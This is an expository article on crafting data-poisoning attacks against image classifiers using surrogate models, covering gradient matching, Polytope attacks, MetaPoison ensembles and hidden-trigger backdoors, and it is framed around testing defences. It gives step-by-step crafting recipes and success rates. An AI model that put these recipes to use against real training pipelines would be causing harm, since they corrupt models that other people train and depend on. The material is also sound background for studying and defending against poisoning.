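# Testing poisoning defences with poisons crafted on surrogate models: ensembles, staggered checkpoints and retraining

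## Why poisons are crafted on substitute models

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of the data that somebody else will use to train a machine-learning model, so that ordinary training gives the model a fault the attacker chose. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. People who build image classifiers often collect training pictures from the web or from users, so outsiders can contribute some of them.

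In a typical attack, described in *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) wanted a newly trained network to label one particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. They left the otter photograph alone and altered pictures of Labradors in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered pictures still look like Labradors and carry the correct label, so a person who checks the data sees nothing wrong. Researchers call such attacks clean-label. The altered pictures made up 0.1% of the training set, about as many as one ImageNet class contains. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, classified the otter as a Labrador after training on this data from random weights. Attacks of this kind do not noticeably lower accuracy on other pictures.

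A poison is a training example that the attacker has altered. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, often 1% or less, and the perturbation bound, ε, caps the change to any pixel value. The victim is the model that somebody else trains on the poisoned data. The attacker never sees the victim, which usually does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the poisons. The attacker therefore has to run crafting, the optimisation that produces the poisons, on a surrogate. This is another network that the attacker trains or downloads. Attackers also use surrogates because the optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, even with every detail of the victim's training.

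### Single targets and hidden triggers

The otter attack targets a single image, while a backdoor attack targets every input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned data, covers both with one definition, in which the attacker picks a set of test inputs and the class the trained model should put them in. In a single-target attack, nobody alters the image at test time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can cause an error on any image by adding the trigger to it.

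Many backdoor attacks also put the visible patch into the training images, where an inspector might notice it. In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisons carry only small perturbations, and the patch does not appear until the attacker adds it to an input to the finished model. Geiping and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker needs access to the test input as well as the training data, but does not have to choose the target image in advance.

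*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), adds indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise the error rate on all test data. This attack matters for transfer mainly because researchers first developed several of the optimisation methods for it.

### The two-level problem

Write the training set as images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and let the attacker add a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each of the first $P$ images. A network with weights $\theta$ turns an image $x$ into a prediction $F(x,\theta)$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from a given label. For a target image $x^t$ and the label $y^{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker wants it to receive, the task is

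$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where no entry of any $\Delta_i$ exceeds ε in size and $\Delta_i=0$ for the clean images. The expression on the left is the adversarial loss, which is small when the finished network gives the target the attacker's label. The expression on the right is ordinary training. One minimisation sits inside another, hence the usual name, bilevel problem. The poisons affect the attacker's loss only through the weights $\theta(\Delta)$, and those weights come out of a whole training run. For a hidden-trigger backdoor the adversarial loss becomes an average over many images that carry the trigger, and the rest stays as it is.

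To improve the poisons step by step, the attacker needs to know how the final weights would shift if one pixel of one poison changed. For some simple models, a formula gives the answer. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derives one for support vector machines, whose optimal solution changes smoothly when a training point moves slightly. In the paper's example runs, adding one mislabelled point to 100 images of two handwritten digits raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

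Poisons are much harder to craft for deep networks. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. For a model with $p$ weights, the formula requires inverting a $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives, which takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. With ten million weights, the matrix has $10^{14}$ entries. Some methods avoid building the matrix, but they assume that training has reached an exact optimum, and practitioners often stop training a deep network before that point. The alternative is to differentiate through every step of the training run, which ordinarily means keeping the weights from every step in memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing them by running the training steps backwards and recomputing the weights along the way. They tried this on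 a small convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, and ten poisons barely raised its error.

In 2020 Geiping and colleagues called direct optimisation intractable for deep networks, which is now partly out of date. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that computes exact gradients through complete training runs for models with billions of parameters. The algorithm stores a few checkpoints and replays training from them to recover the states in between, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. On standard training routines, though, the exact gradients were often infinite and gave little guidance. The researchers first had to make the routine smoother, for instance by replacing max pooling with average pooling and scaling down the output of the last layer.

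They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Poisons optimised on the smoothed routine cut accuracy by 14 percentage points under that routine and by 10.2 points under standard training. So even an attack with exact gradients relied on a substitute training routine, and it lost some of its effect on the real one. These figures do not carry over to the otter case, because the attack was indiscriminate and allowed any pixel change that left a valid image. Approximation also remains in use. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) estimates second derivatives with little computation and applies the estimate to indiscriminate poisoning.

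### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues avoid the inner training run by considering a single training step. If the attacker could add the otter photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador retriever", every step that reduced the training loss on that example would also reduce the adversarial loss. A clean-label attacker cannot add the mislabelled photograph, but can look for poisons that push the weights in the direction it would have pushed them.

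Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss at weights $\theta$. If the victim takes a step of size $\alpha$ against its training gradient $g$, the adversarial loss changes, to a first approximation, by

$$-\alpha\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, g\big\rangle .$$

It falls whenever the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Ideal poisons would reproduce the adversarial gradient, in length and direction, at every $\theta$ the victim passes through. Gradient lengths vary too much over the course of training for that, so the crafting objective keeps only the direction:

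$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big\|\cdot\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the adversarial gradient and the summed gradient of the poisons. $\mathcal{B}$ equals 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

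Crafting then runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a network on clean data, or downloads one, and keeps its weights fixed from then on.
2. From the training images that already carry the label $y^{\text{adv}}$, the attacker picks $P$ and adds a random perturbation within the bound to each.
3. The attacker computes $\mathcal{B}$, differentiates it with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers it.
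4. Wherever a perturbation now exceeds ε, the attacker cuts it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection onto the bound.
5. After 250 rounds of steps 3 and 4, the attacker puts the images into the training set with their labels unchanged.

The full recipe also includes randomly cropping and flipping the poisons during crafting, and restarting from new random perturbations. Clean images do not enter the objective, so the attacker needs only the images to be poisoned and one set of trained weights. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues downloaded the weights instead of training a surrogate. On thin networks, which have few channels per layer, they got a stronger attack by matching the length of the gradients as well as their direction.

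### Proposition 1 and its main assumption

The theoretical case for the method is a result that Geiping and colleagues label Proposition 1. It concerns a victim that trains by plain gradient descent, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss over the whole poisoned dataset. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)$ and $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$. Assume that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is bounded below and that its gradient never changes by more than a constant $C$ times the distance the weights move. If, for some fixed $\beta<1$,

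$$\alpha_k C<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)\|},$$

then step $k$ lowers the adversarial loss. If, in addition, $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero. The victim, which minimises only its own loss, then converges to a stationary point of the attacker's.

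Write $a_k$ for the length of the adversarial gradient at $\theta_k$ and $b_k$ for the length of the training gradient there. The first claim follows from a standard inequality for smooth functions,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\le-\alpha_k\,a_k\,b_k\cos\gamma_k+C\,\alpha_k^2\,b_k^2,$$

because under the stated condition the negative term outweighs the last one. (The main text of *Witches' Brew* has the ratio of the gradient lengths upside down. The form above is the one that the proof in the appendix supports.) The second claim needs one more condition, which the proposition omits: the step sizes must not shrink too fast. If each step size is half the one before, the weights can come to rest where the adversarial gradient is still large. A stationary point is also weaker than a successful attack, since the adversarial loss can flatten out while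 the target still receives its true label.

The attack depends most on the assumption that the gradients stay aligned, which Geiping and colleagues call their strongest. Crafting enforces alignment only at the final weights of a surrogate trained on clean data. The victim starts from random weights, takes thousands of training steps and may never come near the surrogate's weights.

The gradient in the proposition also differs from the gradient in the crafting objective. The full training gradient splits into two parts,

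$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\big(G_{\text{clean}}+G_{\text{poison}}\big),$$

and crafting aligns only $G_{\text{poison}}$. At a budget of 1%, clean images outnumber poisons by 99 to 1. The adversarial loss falls only if the push from the poisons exceeds whatever the clean images contribute in the opposite direction. Since the cosine ignores the length of $G_{\text{poison}}$, even perfect alignment on the surrogate does not settle which side wins.

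Measurements during training give the assumption some support. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each training batch for two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on poisoned data and the other on clean data. The cosine was positive for both early in training, but afterwards it stayed positive only for the poisoned network, and training on clean data increased the adversarial loss. Averaging over an epoch, one full pass through the data, can hide individual steps where the cosine was negative, and the measurement covers only one architecture. Still, it shows that poisons crafted on one fixed set of weights can keep working at weights the attacker never saw.

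### Overfitting to the surrogate

A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 images with 3,072 pixel values each, so the attacker can adjust about 1.5 million numbers to match one direction at one weight vector. With that much freedom, the optimiser can exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. The poisons can then overfit to the surrogate's weights, much as a model can overfit to its training examples and do badly on new ones.

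Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, ran into the problem with a different approximation of the two-level problem. Starting from the surrogate's current weights, they take two training steps on data that include the poisons, and then differentiate the adversarial loss that results. Poisons from a single surrogate overfitted to its weights at that particular epoch and failed to steer newly initialised networks. Huang and colleagues drew the lesson that a poisoner has less use for a perfect solution on one model than for a solution that generalises to many. In symbols, the attacker's real problem is

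$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_s(\Delta))\big],$$

where $s$ stands for everything about the victim's training run that the attacker cannot predict, and the expectation averages over the possibilities. A single surrogate amounts to a sample of one; an ensemble of surrogates gives a better estimate of the average.

This also makes exact gradients less useful. An attacker who solved the two-level problem exactly for one random seed would have the best poisons for a training run that will almost certainly never take place. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which exact differentiation for one initialisation led to overfitting, and they regard their two-step approximation as a safeguard against it.

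How badly poisons overfit to the surrogate depends on the attack and the victim. Using gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 from one ResNet-18 surrogate and succeeded every time against newly initialised ResNet-18 victims trained without random crops and flips (budget 1%, ε = 16), so a new random seed alone evidently didn't stop the attack. They cite a 2019 result by Demontis and colleagues that may help explain this. When an attacker alters a test image to fool one model and then tries it on another, how much of the effect is lost depends on how well the two models' gradients align. Gradients plausibly align better between networks with the same architecture and training data than between networks with different architectures.

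The perturbation bound also affects how well poisons transfer. With no bound, the attacker could turn a poison into the target image itself. Its gradient would then match the adversarial gradient at every weight vector of every network, so the poison would not be specific to the surrogate. A tight bound rules this out and leaves only faint patterns whose effect depends on the network that processes them. Transfer should therefore suffer more at ε = 8 than at ε = 32, although the unbounded case does not prove this.

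### What the attacker may not know

| Unknown to the attacker | What can differ between surrogate and victim |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights, order of the training batches, the particular crops and flips |
| Architecture | Number, type and arrangement of layers |
| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay, kind of data augmentation, number of epochs |
| Training data | The clean images that accompany the poisons |
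| Defence | Removal of suspicious images, noise during training, other protective changes |

A gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the seed, while a black-box attacker doesn't know the seed, the architecture or the training settings. Neither term covers whether the attacker knows the rest of the data or the defence, so testers have to state that separately. In an adaptive attack, the designer knew the defence and worked around it.

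Papers label attacker knowledge inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues use "white-box" only for an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. Its victims start from new random weights, so the setting is close to gray-box. Training conditions can also differ within one paper. In *Witches' Brew*, the ImageNet surrogates came pretrained from a public library, while the researchers trained the victims on their own 40-epoch schedule.

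Xu and colleagues prefer to test against the informed attacker because attacks crafted on surrogates lose much of their strength when the victim is unknown. That is a sound choice for estimating the worst threat a defender faces, but it doesn't measure how much protection the defender gets merely because the attacker has to guess.

Surrogates date back to the early optimised attacks. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training data, but admitted that this was unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could draw a surrogate training set from the same distribution. Five years later, Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguished attackers who don't know the training data from those who don't know the learning algorithm. They grouped with the second kind attackers who know the algorithm but use an easier model because they cannot solve the resulting optimisation problem.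 They also ran the first systematic test of whether poisons crafted on one learning algorithm work on another, using spam and ransomware detection. Poisons crafted on one linear classifier worked about equally well on another but less well on a small neural network, and poisons crafted on the neural network had little effect on the linear classifiers. By 2022, according to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks relied on surrogates, even though an attacker can in principle also query the target model and use its outputs to refine the attack.

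### Success rate and transfer gap

For each experiment Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random. A case consists of a target image, a class that the attacker wants it assigned to, and a set of images from that class to alter. They crafted one set of poisons per case and, on CIFAR-10, trained eight new victims on each poisoned dataset. An attack counts as a success only if the victim gives the target the attacker's label. If the otter comes out as a beaver, the attack has failed. With $n$ cases and $m$ victims per case, the success rate is

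$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{victim } v \text{ gives target } c \text{ the label } y_c^{\text{adv}}\big].$$

The result for each ImageNet case, including the otter, comes from training a single victim model. A backdoor's success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label, averaged over victim models.

Eight victims that share a target tend to agree, so eighty victims on CIFAR-10 give less information than eighty independent trials would. Xu and colleagues ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, with eight victims for each attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of attacks succeeded on all eight victims and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. If other targets behave similarly, a random draw of ten cases has roughly a 15% chance of including none of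 these hard cases, and adding victims per case does not reduce that chance. Much of the difficulty can be predicted from clean training, because the hardest images to poison are those that clean networks classify correctly at almost every epoch, from almost every random start.

The transfer gap compares two success rates on the same kind of victim. Write $s(A\to B)$ for the success rate of poisons crafted on surrogates of type $A$ against victims of type $B$. Then

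$$\text{gap}(A\to B)=s(B\to B)-s(A\to B).$$

The transfer gap compares poisons from different surrogates on the same victim model, because some architectures are harder to poison than others. Suppose poisons crafted on $A$ succeed 90% of the time on $A$ and 40% of the time on $B$, while poisons crafted on $B$ succeed 70% of the time on $B$. The transfer gap from $A$ to $B$ is $70 - 40 = 30$ points. Subtracting 40 from 90 would give 50, but 20 of those points would reflect only that $B$ is harder to poison than $A$, even with poisons crafted on $B$ itself.

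The gap between two success rates is uncertain because both rates are. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons in *Witches' Brew*, the standard error of a single success rate over ten cases reached almost 13 points. If two independent rates each have a standard error of 8 points, the gap between them has a standard error of about 11, so a measured gap of 15 points could easily be noise. Using the same targets and images for both rates usually reduces the error, since an easy or hard target then affects both rates alike. Geiping and colleagues did this when they compared attack methods, by fixing the random seeds that select the cases.

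## Choosing the surrogates: how many, which networks, which stage of training

An attacker who cannot see the victim can craft the poisons against several surrogates at once. Write $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(S)}$ for the weights of $S$ surrogates and $\mathcal{C}(\Delta,\theta)$ for the loss that the crafting method computes on one network. In gradient matching, $\mathcal{C}$ is the alignment loss $\mathcal{B}$. The attacker then solves

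$$\min_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal{C}\big(\Delta,\theta^{(i)}\big)$$

under the same budget and perturbation bound as before. One set of poisons has to work on all $S$ networks, which curbs overfitting to any one of them. The attacker averages losses rather than weights, so the networks can have different architectures. The losses do need a comparable scale, or one network will dominate the average. $\mathcal{B}$ always lies between 0 and 2, so gradient matching meets this condition without further work. Each crafting step takes about $S$ times as much computing as it would with one surrogate.

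How much an ensemble helps depends on how its members differ. Take a fixed set of poisons, and suppose that its effect varies between architectures with variance $\tau^2$ and between seeds of one architecture with variance $\sigma^2$. If the attacker draws $S$ surrogates evenly from $A$ randomly chosen architectures, the average effect on the surrogates differs from the average over all possible victims with variance

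$$\frac{\tau^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma^2}{S}.$$

Adding a fifth ResNet-18 to four others reduces only the $\sigma^2$ term. That is enough for an attacker who knows the architecture, but one who has to guess it also needs surrogates with different architectures. The formula is optimistic because crafting tunes the poisons to the same surrogates used for the estimate.

Training stage differs from seed and architecture because a victim trained from random weights will pass through early, middle and late training, with the poisons acting on it throughout. The attacker doesn't know which seed the victim will have, but does know it will go through these stages, and can sample them by using surrogates at different points in training.

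### Many architectures: Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope

Researchers had already used ensembles to alter test images so that they fool an unknown model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to clean-label poisoning in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. They point out that poisoning is harder. A model attacked at test time has a fixed boundary between classes, even if the attacker doesn't know it, but a poisoning victim forms its boundary while training on the poisons.

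Their victims used transfer learning. In the simplest form, the victim uses a pretrained network as a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns each image into a vector, and trains only a linear classifier on those vectors. An earlier attack, feature collision, changes a poison until its feature vector nearly matches the target's. On a different extractor the two vectors are usually no longer close, and the attack fails.

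Zhu and colleagues surround the target instead. A linear classifier assigns each class a convex region of feature space, so if the region contains all the poisons, it also contains every weighted average of them. The attacker therefore looks for $k$ poisons whose feature vectors form a polytope with the target inside it, hence the name Convex Polytope. With $S$ extractors $\phi_i$, the objective is

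$$\min_{\Delta,\,c}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j+\Delta_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x^t)\|^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}=1.$$

The denominator puts networks with long and short feature vectors on the same scale. Each surrogate has its own weights $c_{ij}$, so the target may sit at a different point of the polytope in each network.

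For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained six architectures on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained each at three rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, which gave 18 surrogates. They also left dropout on while crafting the poisons, so each step used a new random sub-network of each surrogate, which added variety without using more memory. To make the victim's classifier label a particular frog image as a ship, they altered five ship pictures, 1% of the 500 images on which the victim trained that classifier. They repeated this for 50 frogs.

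Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but were trained with different seeds. The other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, had architectures that no surrogate used. Convex Polytope succeeded in about half the cases or more on most victims, while feature collision with the same 18 surrogates stayed below 50% on all of them. So an ensemble alone did not make up for an objective that transfers badly. The victims' feature extractors were trained on the same 48,000 images as the surrogates, which made the black-box test easier for the attacker than a real attack would be.

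Victims that retrain the whole network on the small dataset, including the feature extractor, are harder to poison. Poisons that surrounded the target only in the last layer's features almost never worked against them. Zhu and colleagues then applied the objective at several layers of 12 surrogates from four architectures. Success rose above 60% on victims with those architectures, but the poisons still hardly ever worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates'.

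*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) kept the surrogates and changed the objective. Convex Polytope's objective stops improving once the target lies just inside the polytope, so a small difference between surrogate and victim can leave the target outside it. Bullseye Polytope fixes every $c_{ij}$ at $1/k$, so crafting pulls the average of the poisons' feature vectors towards the target and leaves the target near the polytope's centre.

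The change also removes the search for the coefficients, which took about 15 of the 17 GPU-hours that Convex Polytope needed for five poisons. Bullseye Polytope ran the same 4,000 steps in 47 minutes. To check that centring mattered, and not just fixing the coefficients, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed coefficients. The more even sets generally did better, especially on unfamiliar architectures.

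Because their objective fluctuates strongly from one random dropout sub-network to the next, they also drew three sub-networks per surrogate at each step and averaged the feature vectors. When victims retrained the whole network, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by 18.25 percentage points with one draw and by 26.75 with three. With linear classifiers, the lead was 7.44 points with three draws and 8.38 with five. Those two figures are averages over all crafting steps, so they partly reflect Bullseye Polytope's faster improvement. Extra draws did not help Convex Polytope, and neither attack worked when the victim retrained all layers of a GoogLeNet.

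Most of these results concern frogs and ships, the pair of classes that Zhu and colleagues chose. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with linear classifiers and found an average success rate of 40.83%, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. Testing only on frogs and ships therefore makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is on average.

#### The same attack with one surrogate

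Aghakhani and colleagues also report results from a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which the attacker has a single pretrained ResNet-18 and ε is 8. Each figure below comes from 100 trials in which the victim trains only a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim's feature extractor | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 33% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 with other weights | 7% | 10% |
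| ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG11, MobileNetV2 | 4–8% | 6–9% |

In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by 75 percentage points when only the victim's weights were new, and changing the architecture as well made little further difference. With 18 surrogates and nearly the same perturbation bound, Aghakhani and colleagues measured an average success rate of 33% over eight victims, none of which shared weights with a surrogate. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark's feature extractors were trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and its victims on more images. But the difference between the two studies' results is large, and the perturbation bound doesn't explain it.

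Gradient matching from one ResNet-18 did far better on new seeds when victims trained from random weights. One plausible reason is that poisons cannot influence a frozen extractor's features, so their success depends on where the victim's features happen to lie. Attacks built for fixed features tend to fail when the features form during training. When Geiping and colleagues used the bullseye objective in their own crafting procedure with one surrogate, the poisons fooled 3.75% of ResNet-18 victims trained from random weights, compared with 90% for gradient matching. On a shallow six-layer network with ε = 32, the rates were much closer, at 78.75% for bullseye and 86.25% for gradient matching.

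### Different training stages: MetaPoison

MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues that looks two training steps ahead, was built for victims that train from random weights. The attacker keeps 24 surrogates at different stages of training and works through the following procedure:

1. Before crafting starts, the attacker trains the surrogates on clean data, the first for one epoch, the second for two, and so on up to 24.
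2. At each crafting step, the attacker copies every surrogate and trains the copy for two steps on data that include the current poisons. The attacker then computes the adversarial loss of each copy on the target.
3. The attacker averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average with respect to the poisons' pixels, adjusts the pixels and projects them back onto the allowed range.
4. The attacker throws the copies away and trains each original surrogate for one more epoch on clean data.
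5. When a surrogate passes the last epoch of the schedule, the attacker gives it new random weights and starts it again at epoch 0.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the poisons have had 60 updates.

A small example with four surrogates and a last epoch of 4 shows how the stages rotate. Each entry is the number of epochs a surrogate has trained for when the attacker updates the poisons.

| Crafting step | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Surrogate 4 |
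|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 (new weights) |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 (new weights) | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 (new weights) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 (new weights) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every update averages over four of the five stages, so the poisons cannot specialise in late training and stop working on a network that has only just started. By step 6 the stages are the same as at the start, but all four surrogates have new weights. The full schedule repeats every 25 steps. Over 60 updates, the attacker uses about 80 different sets of starting weights while holding only 24 networks at a time.

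The staggered surrogates cover only the early part of the victim's training. Huang and colleagues trained their victims for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, but trained no surrogate for more than 24. The poisons still succeeded 40–90% of the time at a 1% budget, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Either the first 24 epochs matter most, or poisons crafted for them keep much of their effect later in training.

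#### What the ablations support

Huang and colleagues tested several parts of the design separately. Poisons crafted on one surrogate had failed, but success tended to rise with ensemble size and levelled off at around 24 surrogates, so they used 24. None of these tests compares a staggered ensemble with an equally large one whose members are all at the same stage of training, so the contribution of staggering itself is unknown.

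To test reinitialisation, they kept each surrogate's original starting weights throughout crafting. Over 100 victim training runs, success was 51%, against 60% with new random weights. They call the improvement modest but significant. If each figure rests on 100 independent runs, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily have produced it. One would expect some gain from using more starting weights, but a tester shouldn't count on its size.

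The number of look-ahead steps mattered less. One step gave weaker poisons, two to nine steps all gave about the same result, and twelve did slightly better.

Another test bears on how long to craft the poisons. Huang and colleagues altered pictures of frogs, with a budget of 10%, so that an aeroplane would be classified as a frog. Their loss was negative when the target received the attacker's label and positive otherwise. The average loss over the 24 surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 by step 25 of crafting and then stayed level. But when the researchers saved the poisons at intervals and trained 20 new victims on each saved version, success on the victims kept rising up to step 200.

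The two curves diverge because the crafting loss measures the effect on the target of only two training steps, whereas a victim accumulates the effect of thousands. The crafting loss never fell below zero, so even the finished poisons did not, on average, flip the target within two steps. Someone who stopped at step 25 because the loss had flattened would have tested a defence against needlessly weak poisons. The default of 60 steps may also be too few, although the evidence comes from one pair of classes and an unusually large budget. It is safer to save the poisons at several points during crafting and train victims on each version.

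Huang and colleagues crafted poisons for one photograph of a bird six times, with a different random seed each time, and trained 300 victim models on each set. The six distributions of the victims' adversarial loss overlapped almost perfectly. If that holds for other targets, a tester with an ensemble as large as theirs learns more from trying a new target than from crafting poisons again for the same one.

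A large ensemble doesn't guarantee a strong attack. When Geiping and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-18 with ε = 16, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time with 24 surrogates, while gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with one. The comparison may understate MetaPoison's strength, because its designers had tuned it for ε = 8 combined with a slight recolouring of the image. Still, the number of surrogates is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's objective, so a test report should give both.

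### Copies of one architecture in gradient matching

When the attacker knows the architecture, the obvious ensemble is several copies of that network trained from different random starting weights. Two teams measured how this ensemble affects gradient matching.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to a hidden-trigger backdoor, poisoning the images with the largest training gradients. For the comparison, they trained ResNet-18 surrogates on clean data and kept them fixed during crafting. The table compares their results with those of two single-target experiments by Geiping and colleagues. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 victims and a budget of 1%.

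| Experiment | Surrogates | Success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, ε = 16 | 1 | 63.49% (± 6.13) |
| | 2 | 64.70% (± 5.65) |
| | 4 | 74.81% (± 4.10) |
| Geiping and colleagues, ε = 16, no cropping or flipping during crafting | 1 | 32.50% (± 12.27) |
| | 8 | 78.75% (± 11.77) |
| Geiping and colleagues, benchmark with 100 cases, ε = 8 | 1 | 45% |
| | 4 | 55% |

In the experiment without cropping or flipping during crafting, the victims themselves trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. (The paper marks the eight-surrogate victims as trained without such changes, but its comparison makes sense only if they had them, because one surrogate reached 100% on victims without them.)

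The differences in the table are noisy. In the backdoor experiment, four surrogates gained 11.3 points over one, with a standard error of 7.4 if the two rates are independent. Adding a second surrogate gained about one point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 10-point gain on the benchmark has a standard error of about 7. Neither the 11.3-point gain nor the 10-point gain would be convincing alone, but they agree with each other and with the much larger gain from eight surrogates. Souri and colleagues would have needed three to four times as many cases to establish an 11-point improvement reliably.

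The size of the gain seems to depend on what else protects the poisons from overfitting. It was 46 points when the attacker did not crop or flip the poisons during crafting, and about 10 points in the other two experiments, where the attacker did so at every step. Geiping and colleagues describe the benefit of ensembles as modest but stable, though ensembles require much more training, and they used none on ImageNet. They also found that larger ensembles benefit from more restarts.

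Adding surrogates of the same architecture helped only against victims of that architecture. On the benchmark, going from one ResNet-18 surrogate to four changed the attack's success rate from 36% to 37% on MobileNetV2 victims and from 8% to 7% on VGG11 victims. This fits the variance formula, in which adding seeds does not reduce the variance between architectures.

### Which network makes a good surrogate

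In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues looked for properties that predict how well an attack transfers from surrogate to victim. They studied test-time attacks and indiscriminate poisoning on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models from logistic regression to convolutional networks. They identified three influences on transfer, which are gradient alignment, the victim's sensitivity to changes in its input, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies.

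A short calculation shows where sensitivity and alignment come from. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the pixels on the surrogate, and $g$ the same gradient on the victim. Suppose the attacker may move the image by a distance $r$ and chooses the direction that looks best on the surrogate. To a first approximation, the objective on the victim improves by

$$r\,\frac{\langle \hat g,g\rangle}{\|\hat g\|}=r\,\|g\|\cos(\hat g,g).$$

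An attacker with access to the victim would have gained $r\,\|g\|$. The length $\|g\|$ measures how vulnerable the victim is, and the cosine gives the share of that gain that an attack crafted on the surrogate achieves. For poisoning, $g$ has to include the poison's effect on the victim's training, which makes it much harder to compute.

The same reasoning suggests why ensembles show diminishing returns. Imagine that every network's gradient consists of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, at right angles to everything else, and that the shared part makes up a fraction $q$ of the squared length. For the average gradient of $S$ surrogates, the cosine with the victim's gradient is then

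$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q+(1-q)/S}}.$$

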